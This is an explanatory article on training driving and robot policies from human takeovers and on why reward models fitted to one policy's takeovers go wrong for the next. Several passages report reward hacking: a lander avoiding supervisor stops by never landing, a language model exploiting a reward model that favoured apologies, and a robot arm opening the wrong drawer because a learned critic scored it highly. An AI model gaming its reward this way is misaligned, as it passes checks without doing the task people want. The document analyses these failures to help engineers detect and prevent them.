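Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the person would do. Q̄(s) is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do, since they must decide whether to take over before they see its action. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

With c = 1, the person takes over half the time when their own action is better by 1, 98% of the time when it is better by 3, and almost every time when it is better by 10. A car about to scrape the lorry's mirror can therefore get the same label in the log as a car about to hit the lorry at full speed. A difference of 2 with c = 1 gives the same takeover probability, 84%, as a difference of 3 with c = 2, so a model cannot use the takeovers alone to distinguish a fairly good car with a strict driver from a worse car with a tolerant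 one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also learn from the steps without a takeover, which suggest that the robot's expected action was at most slightly worse than the person's. This uses far more of the log, but it relies on the person paying attention.

The model may also lack information that the driver used. LaND bases its forecast on a single image, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to how the last several steps have gone. Richer records do not fully solve this, since Wang and Zhou used speed, closing rate and looming but still predicted disengagements only moderately well.

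A further difficulty is that the takeover prevents the outcome the driver feared. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat switching a robot off as a choice between two paths. In one, the robot stops where it is. In the other, it carries on as planned. Switching it off implies that

r(stopping) ≥ r(carrying on),

or, if people sometimes choose badly, that this is probably true. For a driver takeover, the driver's own path replaces stopping. The log contains that path, but it can contain the other one only as a plan. The inequality can therefore be wrong when the driver misjudged what the car was about to do.

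Each takeover adds only one such inequality, and many reward functions satisfy them all. Suppose a fleet records 20 takeovers near parked lorries, all on busy streets at over 30 km/h. A penalty on leaving too little room would explain them, but so would a penalty on being near a lorry at all, or on driving faster than 30 km/h on a busy street. The first penalty makes the car move over, the second makes it avoid streets where lorries park, and the third makes it slow to 30 km/h on every busy street.

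Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a moon lander simulation. A supervisor program stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed, and the takeovers contained no evidence against this solution.

Pronovost and colleagues also worked out when takeovers are enough to identify a good policy. They take all the policies that cause the fewest takeovers and measure how informative the takeovers are by the largest difference in true reward between any two of them. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy is left. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action in one situation, a huge number of policies are left, and most of them may be poor. Drivers who step in only when frightened probably leave a large difference in reward between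 the remaining policies.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the starting policy π₀ to choose among the remaining policies. It adds ω log π₀(a | s) to the usual penalty of −1 for a takeover, where ω is a small weight. Suppose π₀ gives a gentle descent a probability of 0.5 and hovering 0.01, and neither leads to a takeover. With ω = 0.1, the added terms are −0.07 and −0.46, so descending earns more reward. The lander learned to land with this addition.

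RIFT helps only if the starting policy contains information that the takeovers lack. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by starting from a policy that had learned only from takeovers. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it. All their tests used simulated supervisors, but the basic point does not depend on who supervises. Besides takeovers, a reward model for driving needs another source of information about where the car should go and how, such as a route, human demonstrations or an existing policy.

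### Learning only the missing part of the reward

A company that wants to improve a production car already has a policy that drives reasonably well. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, use this policy to reduce what they have to learn. They assume that the person's reward is the old reward plus a missing part:

r_person(s, a) = r_old(s, a) + w · f(s, a)

Here f is a list of features, such as which lane the car is in, and w gives each feature a weight. The method learns only w. It does not need the old reward, because the old policy's action probabilities contain enough information about it to train the new policy. RIFT uses the same technique.

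Learning a reward from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues use a version that assumes people are exponentially more likely to choose a path the higher its reward. Their method repeats these steps:

1. A person supervises the policy and takes over whenever they prefer to drive differently.
2. The current policy drives in a simulator, and the method measures how often each feature occurs there and in the person's own driving.
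3. It raises the weight of features that are more common in the person's driving and lowers the weight of those that are less common.
4. It retrains the policy with the new weights and returns to step 2 until the differences are small. Then the person supervises the new policy.

The process ends when the person drives for less than a set share of the time.

In one test, a car drove on a simulated three-lane highway. Its old reward penalised collisions and favoured speed, so the car changed lanes freely. Chen and colleagues told the supervisor to keep it in the right-hand lane where possible, a preference the old reward did not include. In another test, a real robot arm had to learn to push a wine bottle near its base so that the bottle would not tip over. Chen and colleagues counted how many steps the person had to control before the person's share of the driving fell below 5%.

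| Method | Highway | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 654 | 423 |
| Learning the whole reward, from the old policy | 1,270 | 564 |
| Learning the whole reward, from a random policy | 2,482 | 879 |

These are averages of only three trials per method. In eight trials on the highway with a program as the supervisor, MEReQ again needed about half as many steps as learning the whole reward, 2,252 against 4,330. When Chen and colleagues stopped at a share of 10% instead of 5%, the gap was smaller, 1,201 steps against 1,612, and the margins of error overlapped.

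The highway test suits the method well because only one preference was missing, and Chen and colleagues had included a feature for it. If a real car's features did not include the gap to parked vehicles, the method would have to attribute the lorry takeovers to another feature, such as speed. The method also does not distinguish a fault from a preference, such as the wish to exceed the speed limit.

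Fewer takeovers also make training less stable, because the few remaining stretches of human driving differ a lot from one another. Chen and colleagues therefore also count the early part of each uninterrupted stretch of automated driving as driving the person approves of. On the simulated highway, this made the policy's performance steadier but did not noticeably reduce the number of steps the person had to control. The method also needs a simulator in which the policy can drive between rounds, and errors in the simulated traffic's behavior would distort the comparison in step 2.

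### Preferring the driver's correction to the car's plan

Engineers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of actions. In each pair, a⁺ is the driver's correction and a⁻ is what the car would have done in the same situation. A common loss for such a pair is

−log σ(β[log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 60% to driving on towards the lorry and 5% to steering out. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.83. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely and to 0.58 when the probabilities have swapped. The policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward, so training leaves no separate model that a planner or simulator could use.

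Liu and colleagues use a version of this loss in TakeAD, with a small added margin. Their policy chooses among 4,096 possible paths and a short list of steering, throttle and brake commands. The rejected action is the one to which the policy currently gives the highest probability, and the loss is zero when that action is the expert's.

They tested the policy on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completed with how many rules it broke, and the success rate counts routes that it finished on time with no violations. One comparison separated the effect of copying the expert from that of the preferences:

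| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Copying, then preferences | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Preferences alone raised the success rate more than copying alone did, which supports the idea that a car also has to learn what to avoid. Repeating the cycle raised the driving score to 71.39 and the success rate to 40.83%, but there was no further gain after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the underlying policy, which cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones. The expert program had a success rate of 83.49%.

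A handwritten rule pressed the accelerator for one second if the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any training on takeovers, this rule raised the driving score by 5.5 points, more than any version in the table did, but barely changed the success rate.

The expert in TakeAD reacted promptly and drove well, so its action was the better one in most pairs. Real drivers are less reliable, and the car never finishes the rejected plan. When Ren and colleagues trained their scoring model on pairs from production cars, the resulting policy succeeded in 76.31% of test scenes, compared with 81.39% for their unpaired method.

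Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get several preference pairs from each correction. Their method predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps (one second) if it keeps repeating its current action. It shows this path to the supervisor, who takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road. The method then copies the correction to the first L predicted positions, and the policy learns to prefer the supervisor's action to its own at each one, although neither the car nor the supervisor was ever there. The policy also learns to imitate the supervisor's actual driving.

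If L is small, the pairs cover few of the dangerous positions the car might reach, but if L is large, the copied correction may no longer be right, since a slight turn that clears the lorry from ten metres away is not enough from three. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the human's. One term shrinks as the pairs cover more of the situations the policy meets, and another grows as the copied corrections become less accurate. In the MetaDrive simulator, the best L was 4.

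With a real person supervising, the policy succeeded on 76% of new test roads after 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900. The next best method, proxy value propagation, succeeded on 46%, and the person drove 4,900 steps. Proxy value propagation had reached 86% in the test by Peng and colleagues, but after 40,000 steps, so the newer method's main advantage may be that it learns faster.

Further tests with a program as the supervisor showed that the method needs both of its losses. The full method succeeded on 81% of the roads, compared with 42% without the pairs and 4% without the copying. Replacing the car's action in each pair with a random one reduced success to 38%, so the policy benefits from learning the specific mistake it was about to make. The prediction can be crude, since success was still 78% when Cai and colleagues used a simple formula for the car's motion and assumed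 that all other traffic stood still.

They ran all these tests in simulation and assume that the supervisor always knows the right correction. Their supervisors saw the predicted path on the screen, so they could take over early. A driver in an ordinary car has no such display and often reacts late. In the lorry example, the method would copy the driver's braking to positions even closer to the lorry, and none of the pairs would cover the start of the drift.

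## Why a reward learned under one policy can be wrong for the next

Suppose engineers fit a reward model, r₁, to takeovers from the policy π₁ and use it to train π₂. Even if r₁ predicted drivers' responses to π₁ accurately, it can score π₂ wrongly for four reasons:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example with the parked lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | π₂ reaches situations for which the model had little or no data | π₂ pulls out early and meets a van coming the other way |
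| Anticipation | Drivers react to what they expect the car to do next, and π₂ does something different next | Holding speed alarms the driver of a car that usually brakes late, but not the driver of one that brakes in good time |
| Driver change | The driver's trust, attention or tolerance has shifted | After a month without trouble, the driver is looking at a phone when the car drifts |
| Exploited errors | Training favours whatever the model scores too highly | The model wrongly scores one tight gap as safe, and π₂ learns to aim for it |

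In unfamiliar situations, or when the policy exploits the model's errors, drivers would respond as they did before, but the model predicts their responses badly. Anticipation and driver change alter the responses themselves, so even a model that fitted the old takeovers perfectly would be out of date.

### When old takeovers stay valid

If each takeover has a reward of −1, the expected reward for an action is minus the probability that it provokes a takeover. One reward function can describe both policies only if

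P(takeover | s, a) under π₁ = P(takeover | s, a) under π₂

for every situation and action, and if these probabilities also stay the same over time. A signal that meets this condition is stationary.

The simulated expert in RLIF meets this condition. In Luo and colleagues' formula, the chance of a takeover depends only on the situation, the action, a fixed reference value and a fixed threshold. The reference value is what an action is worth if the reference policy drives afterwards, whichever policy is actually driving. When the car holds its speed towards the lorry for another second, the expert therefore values that action as if a competent driver will then brake. If braking now is worth 100 and holding speed is worth 99, the expert almost always lets the car carry on. An expert who knew that π₁ would brake too late might value holding speed at only 60, and would almost always take over.

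Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not fully represent real people, and they also tested RLIF with a human operator. But training the robot arm to insert a peg took only 20 minutes, which left the operator little time to become more trusting or more demanding.

People's real responses depend on at least three things that the formula leaves out: what they expect the car to do next, what has just happened, and how much they will tolerate before taking over, which can change. For example, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress has stalled, so the same action in the same place can provoke a takeover after a slow approach but not after a brisk one. Engineers can give the reward model the last several seconds of driving from the log, but not the person's expectations or tolerance, because the car does not record either.

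### Unfamiliar situations

In this case drivers' preferences have not changed, but the new policy takes the car into situations the old data does not cover, where the reward model generalises badly.

Suppose a driver dislikes passing too close to the lorry and also dislikes being too far out in the road, and the true cost of leaving a gap of x metres is (x − 1.5)². π₁ leaves gaps of 0.5 or 1 metre, which have costs of 1 and 0.25. A linear model fits both points exactly with a cost of 1.75 − 1.5x, so its predicted cost always falls as the gap widens. It predicts a cost of −2 for a gap of 2.5 metres, although the true cost is 1, the same as for a gap of 0.5 metres. More data from π₁ would not change the line. If engineers fitted the line to gaps of 2 and 2.5 metres instead, it would slope the other way.

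*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general argument for language models trained on human preferences. When a reward model cannot represent the human's reward exactly, the best fit depends on which outputs it learned from, so it changes as the policy changes. Training can then miss the best policy, however long it runs and however much data it has from the old policy. A more flexible model could represent the curve in the lorry example, but two gaps from π₁ would not be enough to determine the curve's shape.

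In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model for video games and simulated robots on comparisons between pairs of one- to two-second clips. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, instead of throughout it, the policy did poorly. The model had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

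A beginner at Pong loses most points, so the early clips probably showed few won points. Similarly, takeovers from a weak driving policy provide plenty of evidence about what alarms drivers behind a parked lorry, but little about how to pass it well.

In this test, a program made every comparison using the game's true score. The program had no expectations and could not become more tolerant, which rules out anticipation and driver change as explanations. Christiano and colleagues blame the change in the situations the policy reached. However, the policy was training against the model the whole time, so errors it exploited in the model may also have contributed.

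The effect is probably smaller between two versions of a mature driving system than between a beginner and an expert at Pong, because most of what π₂ does on an ordinary commute will resemble what π₁ did. The reward is most likely to be wrong for manoeuvres that the update introduced, such as pulling out early.

### Anticipation: the same action under two policies

Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot that moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person takes over because they expect the robot to hit the jar. The takeover formula in *MILE* therefore depends on what the person expects the robot to do, not on what it actually does.

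Suppose a car approaches the parked lorry and holds its speed for one more second. π₁ usually brakes late, and drivers who know this take over 30% of the time. π₂ brakes well, and its drivers take over only 2% of the time, even though the situation and the action are the same. If the effort of taking over is 2.05, the formula gives a 2% takeover rate for drivers who expect the car to do as well as they would, and a 30% rate for drivers who expect it to do worse by 1.53.

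A reward learned from π₁ gives holding speed a score of −0.30. Suppose braking a second earlier never provokes a takeover but loses 0.05 in progress:

| | Hold speed | Brake a second earlier | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from π₁ | −0.30 | −0.05 | Brake earlier |
| Drivers' actual responses to π₂ | −0.02 | −0.05 | Hold speed |

If engineers keep training π₂ with the old reward, it learns to brake needlessly early for every parked lorry. Over 100 lorries, it gives up 5 units of progress to avoid two takeovers. The same mistake occurs whenever the progress lost per lorry is between 0.02 and 0.30 units.

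The error comes from confusing reward with value. Holding speed for a second was harmless, but drivers objected to the late braking that usually followed. The old model counted part of that situation's low value under π₁ as a penalty for holding speed. π₂ no longer brakes late, but the old model still penalizes it for holding speed.

The learned penalty can also be too small. If a later update makes the car brake late again, a reward learned from π₂ deducts only 0.02 for an approach that drivers would interrupt 30% of the time.

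Drivers probably take a while to adjust their expectations after an update. Someone who has used π₁ for a year may keep braking for parked lorries during the first weeks with π₂, so even new takeovers can partly reflect the old policy.

#### Evidence from training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Earlier methods had mostly assumed that it does not. The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each participant first learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

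The dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third it took the detour in every group. After each step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise). MacGlashan and colleagues compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third trip, a step that was the same for all three.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
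|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it improved on what the dog had done before and to punish it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles the advantage of an action,

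A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

which measures how much better the action is than what the policy usually does. Suppose late, moderate and early braking for the lorry have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the car almost always brakes late, moderate braking has an advantage of about +1. If it almost always brakes early, the same moderate braking has an advantage of about −1. And once a car has adopted early braking, the advantage of early braking falls to 0, so a trainer who follows this rule gradually stops praising it. Earlier studies had found that trainers do give less feedback over time, though they may also just get tired.

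The dog study is better evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that feedback equals the advantage. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour should have an advantage of about 0, but participants gave it the lowest ratings. Perhaps they lost patience with a dog that kept ignoring the faster route. The study also can't show whether participants judged a step by what they expected the dog to do next or by what it had done before. And they were deliberately teaching the dog, whereas a driver mainly wants to avoid a crash and can't praise the car by taking over.

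The same paper gives an example of what goes wrong when a learner, in this case an older method called TAMER, treats such feedback as a fixed reward. The experimenters used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a pink ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because this was less than the earlier bursts, the reward the robot expected for staying still fell below the reward it expected for moving, and it moved forward.

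Their own algorithm, COACH, uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour. In trials with the same robot, a trainer taught it each of five behaviours in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback does equal the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges. This weakens the case for COACH but does not affect the result with the dog.

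#### Corrections can also belong to a different plan

A human's corrections after a takeover may suit one policy and not another. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 steps of human correction with what the fully trained robot arm would have done in the same situations. The trained policy's actions were different and had higher values, yet people and policy both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the gap to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

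In the lorry example, a driver might brake and wait behind the lorry until the road is clear. That is a good correction when it is too late for the car to pull out. But if a policy has already begun to move the car over with plenty of room, the same braking could leave the car stopped halfway into the other lane.

### Driver change: trust, attention and tolerance

Driver change means that the same person would respond differently to exactly the same drive, including everything the car does next. This can happen even if the car has not changed, unlike anticipation, where the driver has a good reason to respond differently because the car now behaves differently.

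Suppose, as before, that drivers notice 80 of every 100 faults and take over for half of those. If they become less attentive and notice only 60, takeovers fall from 40 to 30. A model fitted to the later data would give these faults a penalty a quarter smaller, although the driving is just as bad.

The usual assumption is that trust makes people slower to intervene. Zhu and colleagues built this assumption into their experiment by raising the target threshold as the policy improved, so their results can't be used to test it.

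Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, followed 45 people over five 25-minute drives in a simulator, with a day or two between drives. The participants supervised a car that steered, braked and accelerated by itself in city traffic. The car handled everything until the last drive for 22 of them, while for the other 23 it reached its limits five times per drive and prompted them to take over.

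Trust before each drive rose with experience, and by the fourth drive it was clearly higher than before the first. Average trust was also higher in the group whose car had no limits, at 3.54 against 3.21. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that experiencing the system's limits restrains trust. But the group without limits already reported more trust before its first drive, so at least part of the difference predates the drives.

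The evidence on attention is more mixed. Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive. The car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at once, or for ten seconds in any thirty, and these warnings may have kept the total steady. Individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, but Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically.

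Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without warning. It ignored a 10 km/h sign and kept going towards a construction barrier 50 metres past the sign. In the group without earlier limits, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing the sign, if at all, and two crashed. A penalty applied at takeover would come late for most of these drivers. But no driver faced the failure on the first day, so it is unclear how much the four comfortable drives contributed to the slow reactions.

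*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. The paper calls for research that follows drivers over time. The month-long road study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this and found that drivers' attention declined, although it used systems from several years ago.

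#### A better machine can also make people stricter

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found the opposite of what they had expected. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it at any time. Half had a competent robot that would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and half had a weak one that would have succeeded in 25%.

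The researchers had predicted that people would trust the competent robot and correct it later. In fact people corrected it earlier, at least when its movements did not hide where it was going. With ordinary, efficient movements, the competent robot still had 14% of its path left at the first correction and the weak one had 5%. People also made different kinds of mistake:

| | Competent robot | Weak robot |
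|---|---|---|
| Corrected an attempt that would have succeeded | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Let an attempt fail without correcting it | 2.8% | 11.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and object to any sign of trouble, but give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. People may instead have missed corrections on the weak robot because they tired of pushing it, since it needed about 48 corrections in 64 attempts, compared with 16 for the competent one. The published error rates are also hard to reconcile, because the paper reports that 4.1% of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, whereas the rates in the table imply about a quarter. The timing results do not depend on those rates, so they are safer to use.

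Each participant interacted with only one robot, so none of them saw a robot improve. The results still give reason not to assume that takeover thresholds rise as a car gets better. If drivers become less attentive, takeovers from the new policy will understate its faults. If they become more demanding, they will also take over for small faults they used to tolerate. Both could happen at once in the same driver, who might miss a rare danger on the motorway but take over during a slightly clumsy turn in town.

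#### Tesla's distance counter

The on-screen counter that Tesla added to FSD in May 2026, which shows the distance driven without an intervention, may also shift drivers' thresholds for taking over. Tesla Oracle reports that it updates live and resets to zero when the driver takes the wheel, brakes, or accelerates to escape a dangerous situation. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned that this gives drivers an incentive not to disengage when they might need to.

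His concern is plausible, but there seems to be no study of the counter's effect on takeovers. Usage figures alone could not show whether the counter reduced takeovers, because the same update also put FSD, Tesla's robotaxis and its feature for summoning a parked car on a single driving model, which could itself have reduced them.

### Exploited errors: training against a flawed score

Every fitted reward model makes some errors. Training for high scores under that model can push the policy toward driving that the model overrates as well as toward good driving, even if the drivers and the situations stay the same.

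Suppose a planner chooses among 100 paths that are all equally good, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error is 0 for a path picked at random, but about 0.25 for the path with the highest score, because that path has the largest positive error. With 1,000 paths, it is about 0.32. A model can therefore look accurate when tested on logged driving and still consistently overestimate the paths that the planner selects.

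A real model's errors are rarely random in this way. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for a language model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The language model exploited this until its training collapsed, a failure that is at least easy to notice.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a less obvious failure in robot manipulation. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward from Robometer, an existing model that judges from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. Robometer stayed fixed during training. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

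| | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, in simulation | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the true outcome | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Before training, on a physical arm | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Physical arm, trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Physical arm, trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

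Success rose in both cases, so an engineer who checked only the success rate would have thought Robometer was working. Its overall accuracy also looked good, since it ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall accuracy was still high because most failed attempts achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

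Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises the policy for changing too much. The best policy under such training has probabilities found by multiplying the original probability of each outcome by e^(score/τ), then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A smaller τ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the arm opens the right drawer 17% of the time, the wrong one 14% of the time and neither 69% of the time, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the new probabilities are 30%, 25% and 45%. The arm fails to open a drawer less often, but it opens the wrong drawer more often as well as the right one, because both score equally well.

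In a second task, the arm had to stack the right cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Before training, they used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would lead the policy to exploit Robometer. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked, but did not raise it in the other two.

The drawer result also shows that training can exploit a reward error without taking the policy into unfamiliar situations. The untrained arm already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of its attempts, and Robometer already scored those attempts too highly. Training made them more common. In practice, exploited errors and unfamiliar situations often occur together, because a policy searching for high scores also reaches situations with little data.

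A reward fitted to takeovers could fail in the same way. Suppose π₁ usually drifts towards parked lorries until the driver brakes. Occasionally it passes them on a clear road, and occasionally it pulls out and forces an oncoming van to slow down. If drivers rarely take over when a van has to slow down, the reward model scores both kinds of pass well above drifting. Training then replaces drifting with both kinds of pass. The car now gets past most lorries without trouble and drivers take over less often, but it forces more vans to slow down than before.

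An imperfect score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Whether errors cause harm depends on whether they favour behaviour that the policy can learn.

A constant error in the reward matters in driving because the model usually scores each step and trips differ in length. If the model wrongly adds 0.01 to every step, a car that makes ten decisions a second gains 6 in undiscounted reward by arriving a minute late, enough to cancel the penalties for six takeovers at 1 each.

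### If people want the same things, why does the reward change?

One could object that after a software update, people still want a car to get them there safely, comfortably and without delay. On this view, the true reward is the same for π₁ and π₂, and engineers only need a better estimate of it.

This is correct for unfamiliar situations and exploited errors. The 2.5-metre gap and the wrong drawer were always bad choices. But whether a driver takes over also depends on what that driver expects and how closely they are watching. In the lorry example, the drivers of both cars may want equally to avoid the lorry, but they take over at different rates because one car is more likely to hit it.

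A driver's wishes may also change. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues point out in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* that a driver who has just let an aggressive car merge may be less willing to let in the next one. They model this with a separate reward function for each mood and a rule for how other road users' behaviour changes the driver's mood. Their method could learn such changes in simulation.

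In principle, a single fixed reward function could describe every driver response if its inputs included the driver's mood, expectations and tolerance as well as the situation and the action. But a fleet's log does not contain those first three inputs, so a model trained on it can only learn an average over the drivers and policies in its data.

The distinction affects how engineers can use old records. If the problem is unfamiliar situations, they can add new takeovers to the old ones, because both sets reflect the same driver dislikes. If the problem is anticipation, the two sets give different takeover rates for the same action. Suppose the log contains 1,000 approaches to parked lorries under each policy, with 300 takeovers under π₁ and 20 under π₂. A model fitted to all of them estimates a takeover rate of 16% for holding speed. Braking earlier carries a penalty of only 0.05, so the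 car still brakes too early. It correctly holds speed only once approaches under π₁ make up less than about 11% of the data.

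## Updating the reward model, or limiting what is trained against an old one

For some weeks after an update, most of a company's data still comes from the old policy. Suppose the log holds 900 approaches to parked lorries under π₁, with takeovers in 30% of them, and 100 under π₂, with takeovers in 2%. A reward model fitted to all 1,000 estimates a takeover rate of 27.2% for holding speed, although the rate under π₂ is 2%. Engineers can update the reward model with each new version of the software, or they can keep the old model and limit what they change in the policy when training against it.

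The full update is a loop:

1. Deploy π₂ and save its takeovers and its uneventful driving, marked with the software version.
2. Use the old model, r₁, to predict how many takeovers π₂ should have caused, and compare the prediction with the log.
3. Refit the model to get r₂.
4. Rescore the stored driving with r₂.
5. Retrain the policy on the new scores to get π₃, and test it against π₂.
6. Deploy π₃ if it passes, and start again.

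Reward models for language models need similar maintenance. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists fresh data, new annotations, retraining and recalibration among their recurring requirements. Language model developers can pay annotators to grade new outputs at any time, whereas a car company has to wait for drivers to take over.

### Testing the old model on the new version's drives

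The old model gives a takeover probability for every step that π₂ drove. If engineers trained it on balanced batches, they first have to correct these probabilities for the real takeover rate. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of takeovers. For example, 2,000 approaches with an average probability of 2% give 40 expected takeovers.

Suppose drivers took over only 22 times. If the model is right and the takeovers are independent of each other, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 40, and

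P(22 or fewer) = Σ e⁻⁴⁰ 40ᵏ / k! for k = 0 to 22 ≈ 0.0014.

If the old model were still accurate, a count this low would occur about once in 700 times, so the model is probably out of date. But takeovers are not fully independent, because a few nervous drivers may account for many of them. If this makes the variance three times as large, the probability rises to about 5.5%, and the evidence is much weaker.

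A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. If the model predicts 20 takeovers behind lorries and 20 at roundabouts, and the log contains 2 and 38, the predicted total of 40 is still right. Engineers should therefore compare the counts separately for each kind of situation, starting with the manoeuvres that the update changed.

There are two main explanations for the 18 missing takeovers. One is that π₂ drives better in a way that r₁ cannot detect. The prediction of 40 already accounts for any improvement that r₁ can detect, such as a wider gap, because r₁ scored π₂'s own driving. It does not account for drivers' confidence that π₂ will brake in time. The other explanation is that drivers have become more tolerant or less attentive. In the first case, engineers should reduce the penalty. In the second, reducing it would train the car to repeat a fault because people have stopped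 objecting to it.

Replaying fixed clips to drivers could help to separate the two. Suppose drivers said before the update that they would have taken over in 60 of 100 recorded clips. After the update, the company shows the same clips again:

| Clips in which drivers would take over | Takeovers expected from the change in drivers alone | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | Drivers are as strict as before, so the driving improved |
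| 45 | 30 | Drivers became laxer, and the driving also improved |
| 33 | 22 | Laxer drivers explain the whole drop |

The middle column assumes that drivers' tolerance changes by the same proportion when they watch clips as when they are in the car. People who have agreed to watch clips pay attention to them, so this test would miss a driver who has started looking at a phone in the car. A camera facing the driver could measure this inattention.

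Expectations can affect the answers too. Someone used to π₂ may watch an old clip and assume the car is about to brake. Continuing each clip until comfortable braking is no longer possible reduces this problem, because the viewer doesn't have to guess. The company would also need many clips and viewers, because the operators in the GAINS replay test varied so much from one viewing to the next.

### Keeping, down-weighting or dropping old takeovers

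When engineers refit the model, they can give each old visit a weight w between 0 and 1. The estimated takeover rate for holding speed is then

(270w + 2) / (900w + 100).

| Weight of an old visit | Estimated takeover rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 15.3% |
| 1/75 | 5.0% |
| 0 | 2.0% |

If braking a second earlier loses 0.05 in progress, as before, the car correctly holds its speed only when the estimate is below 5%. Each old visit must therefore count for less than 1/75 of a new one, which is almost the same as dropping the old data.

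Dropping it gives the right estimate here, but that estimate is based on only two takeovers. If the true rate were 5%, 100 visits would still produce two or fewer takeovers about 12% of the time, while 400 visits would produce eight or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. Waiting for more data therefore makes the estimate much more reliable.

Discarding all of π₁'s data also removes the evidence that its worst driving led to takeovers. π₂ rarely drifts towards a parked lorry, so a reward model fitted only to π₂'s log may score drifting as harmless, and drifting could return in π₃. Giving all the old data the same weight is therefore a poor choice. Engineers can keep the old records for situations where r₁ still predicts takeovers well, such as drifting, and reduce their weight where r₁ predicts takeovers poorly, such as holding speed.

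### Fine-tuning or starting again

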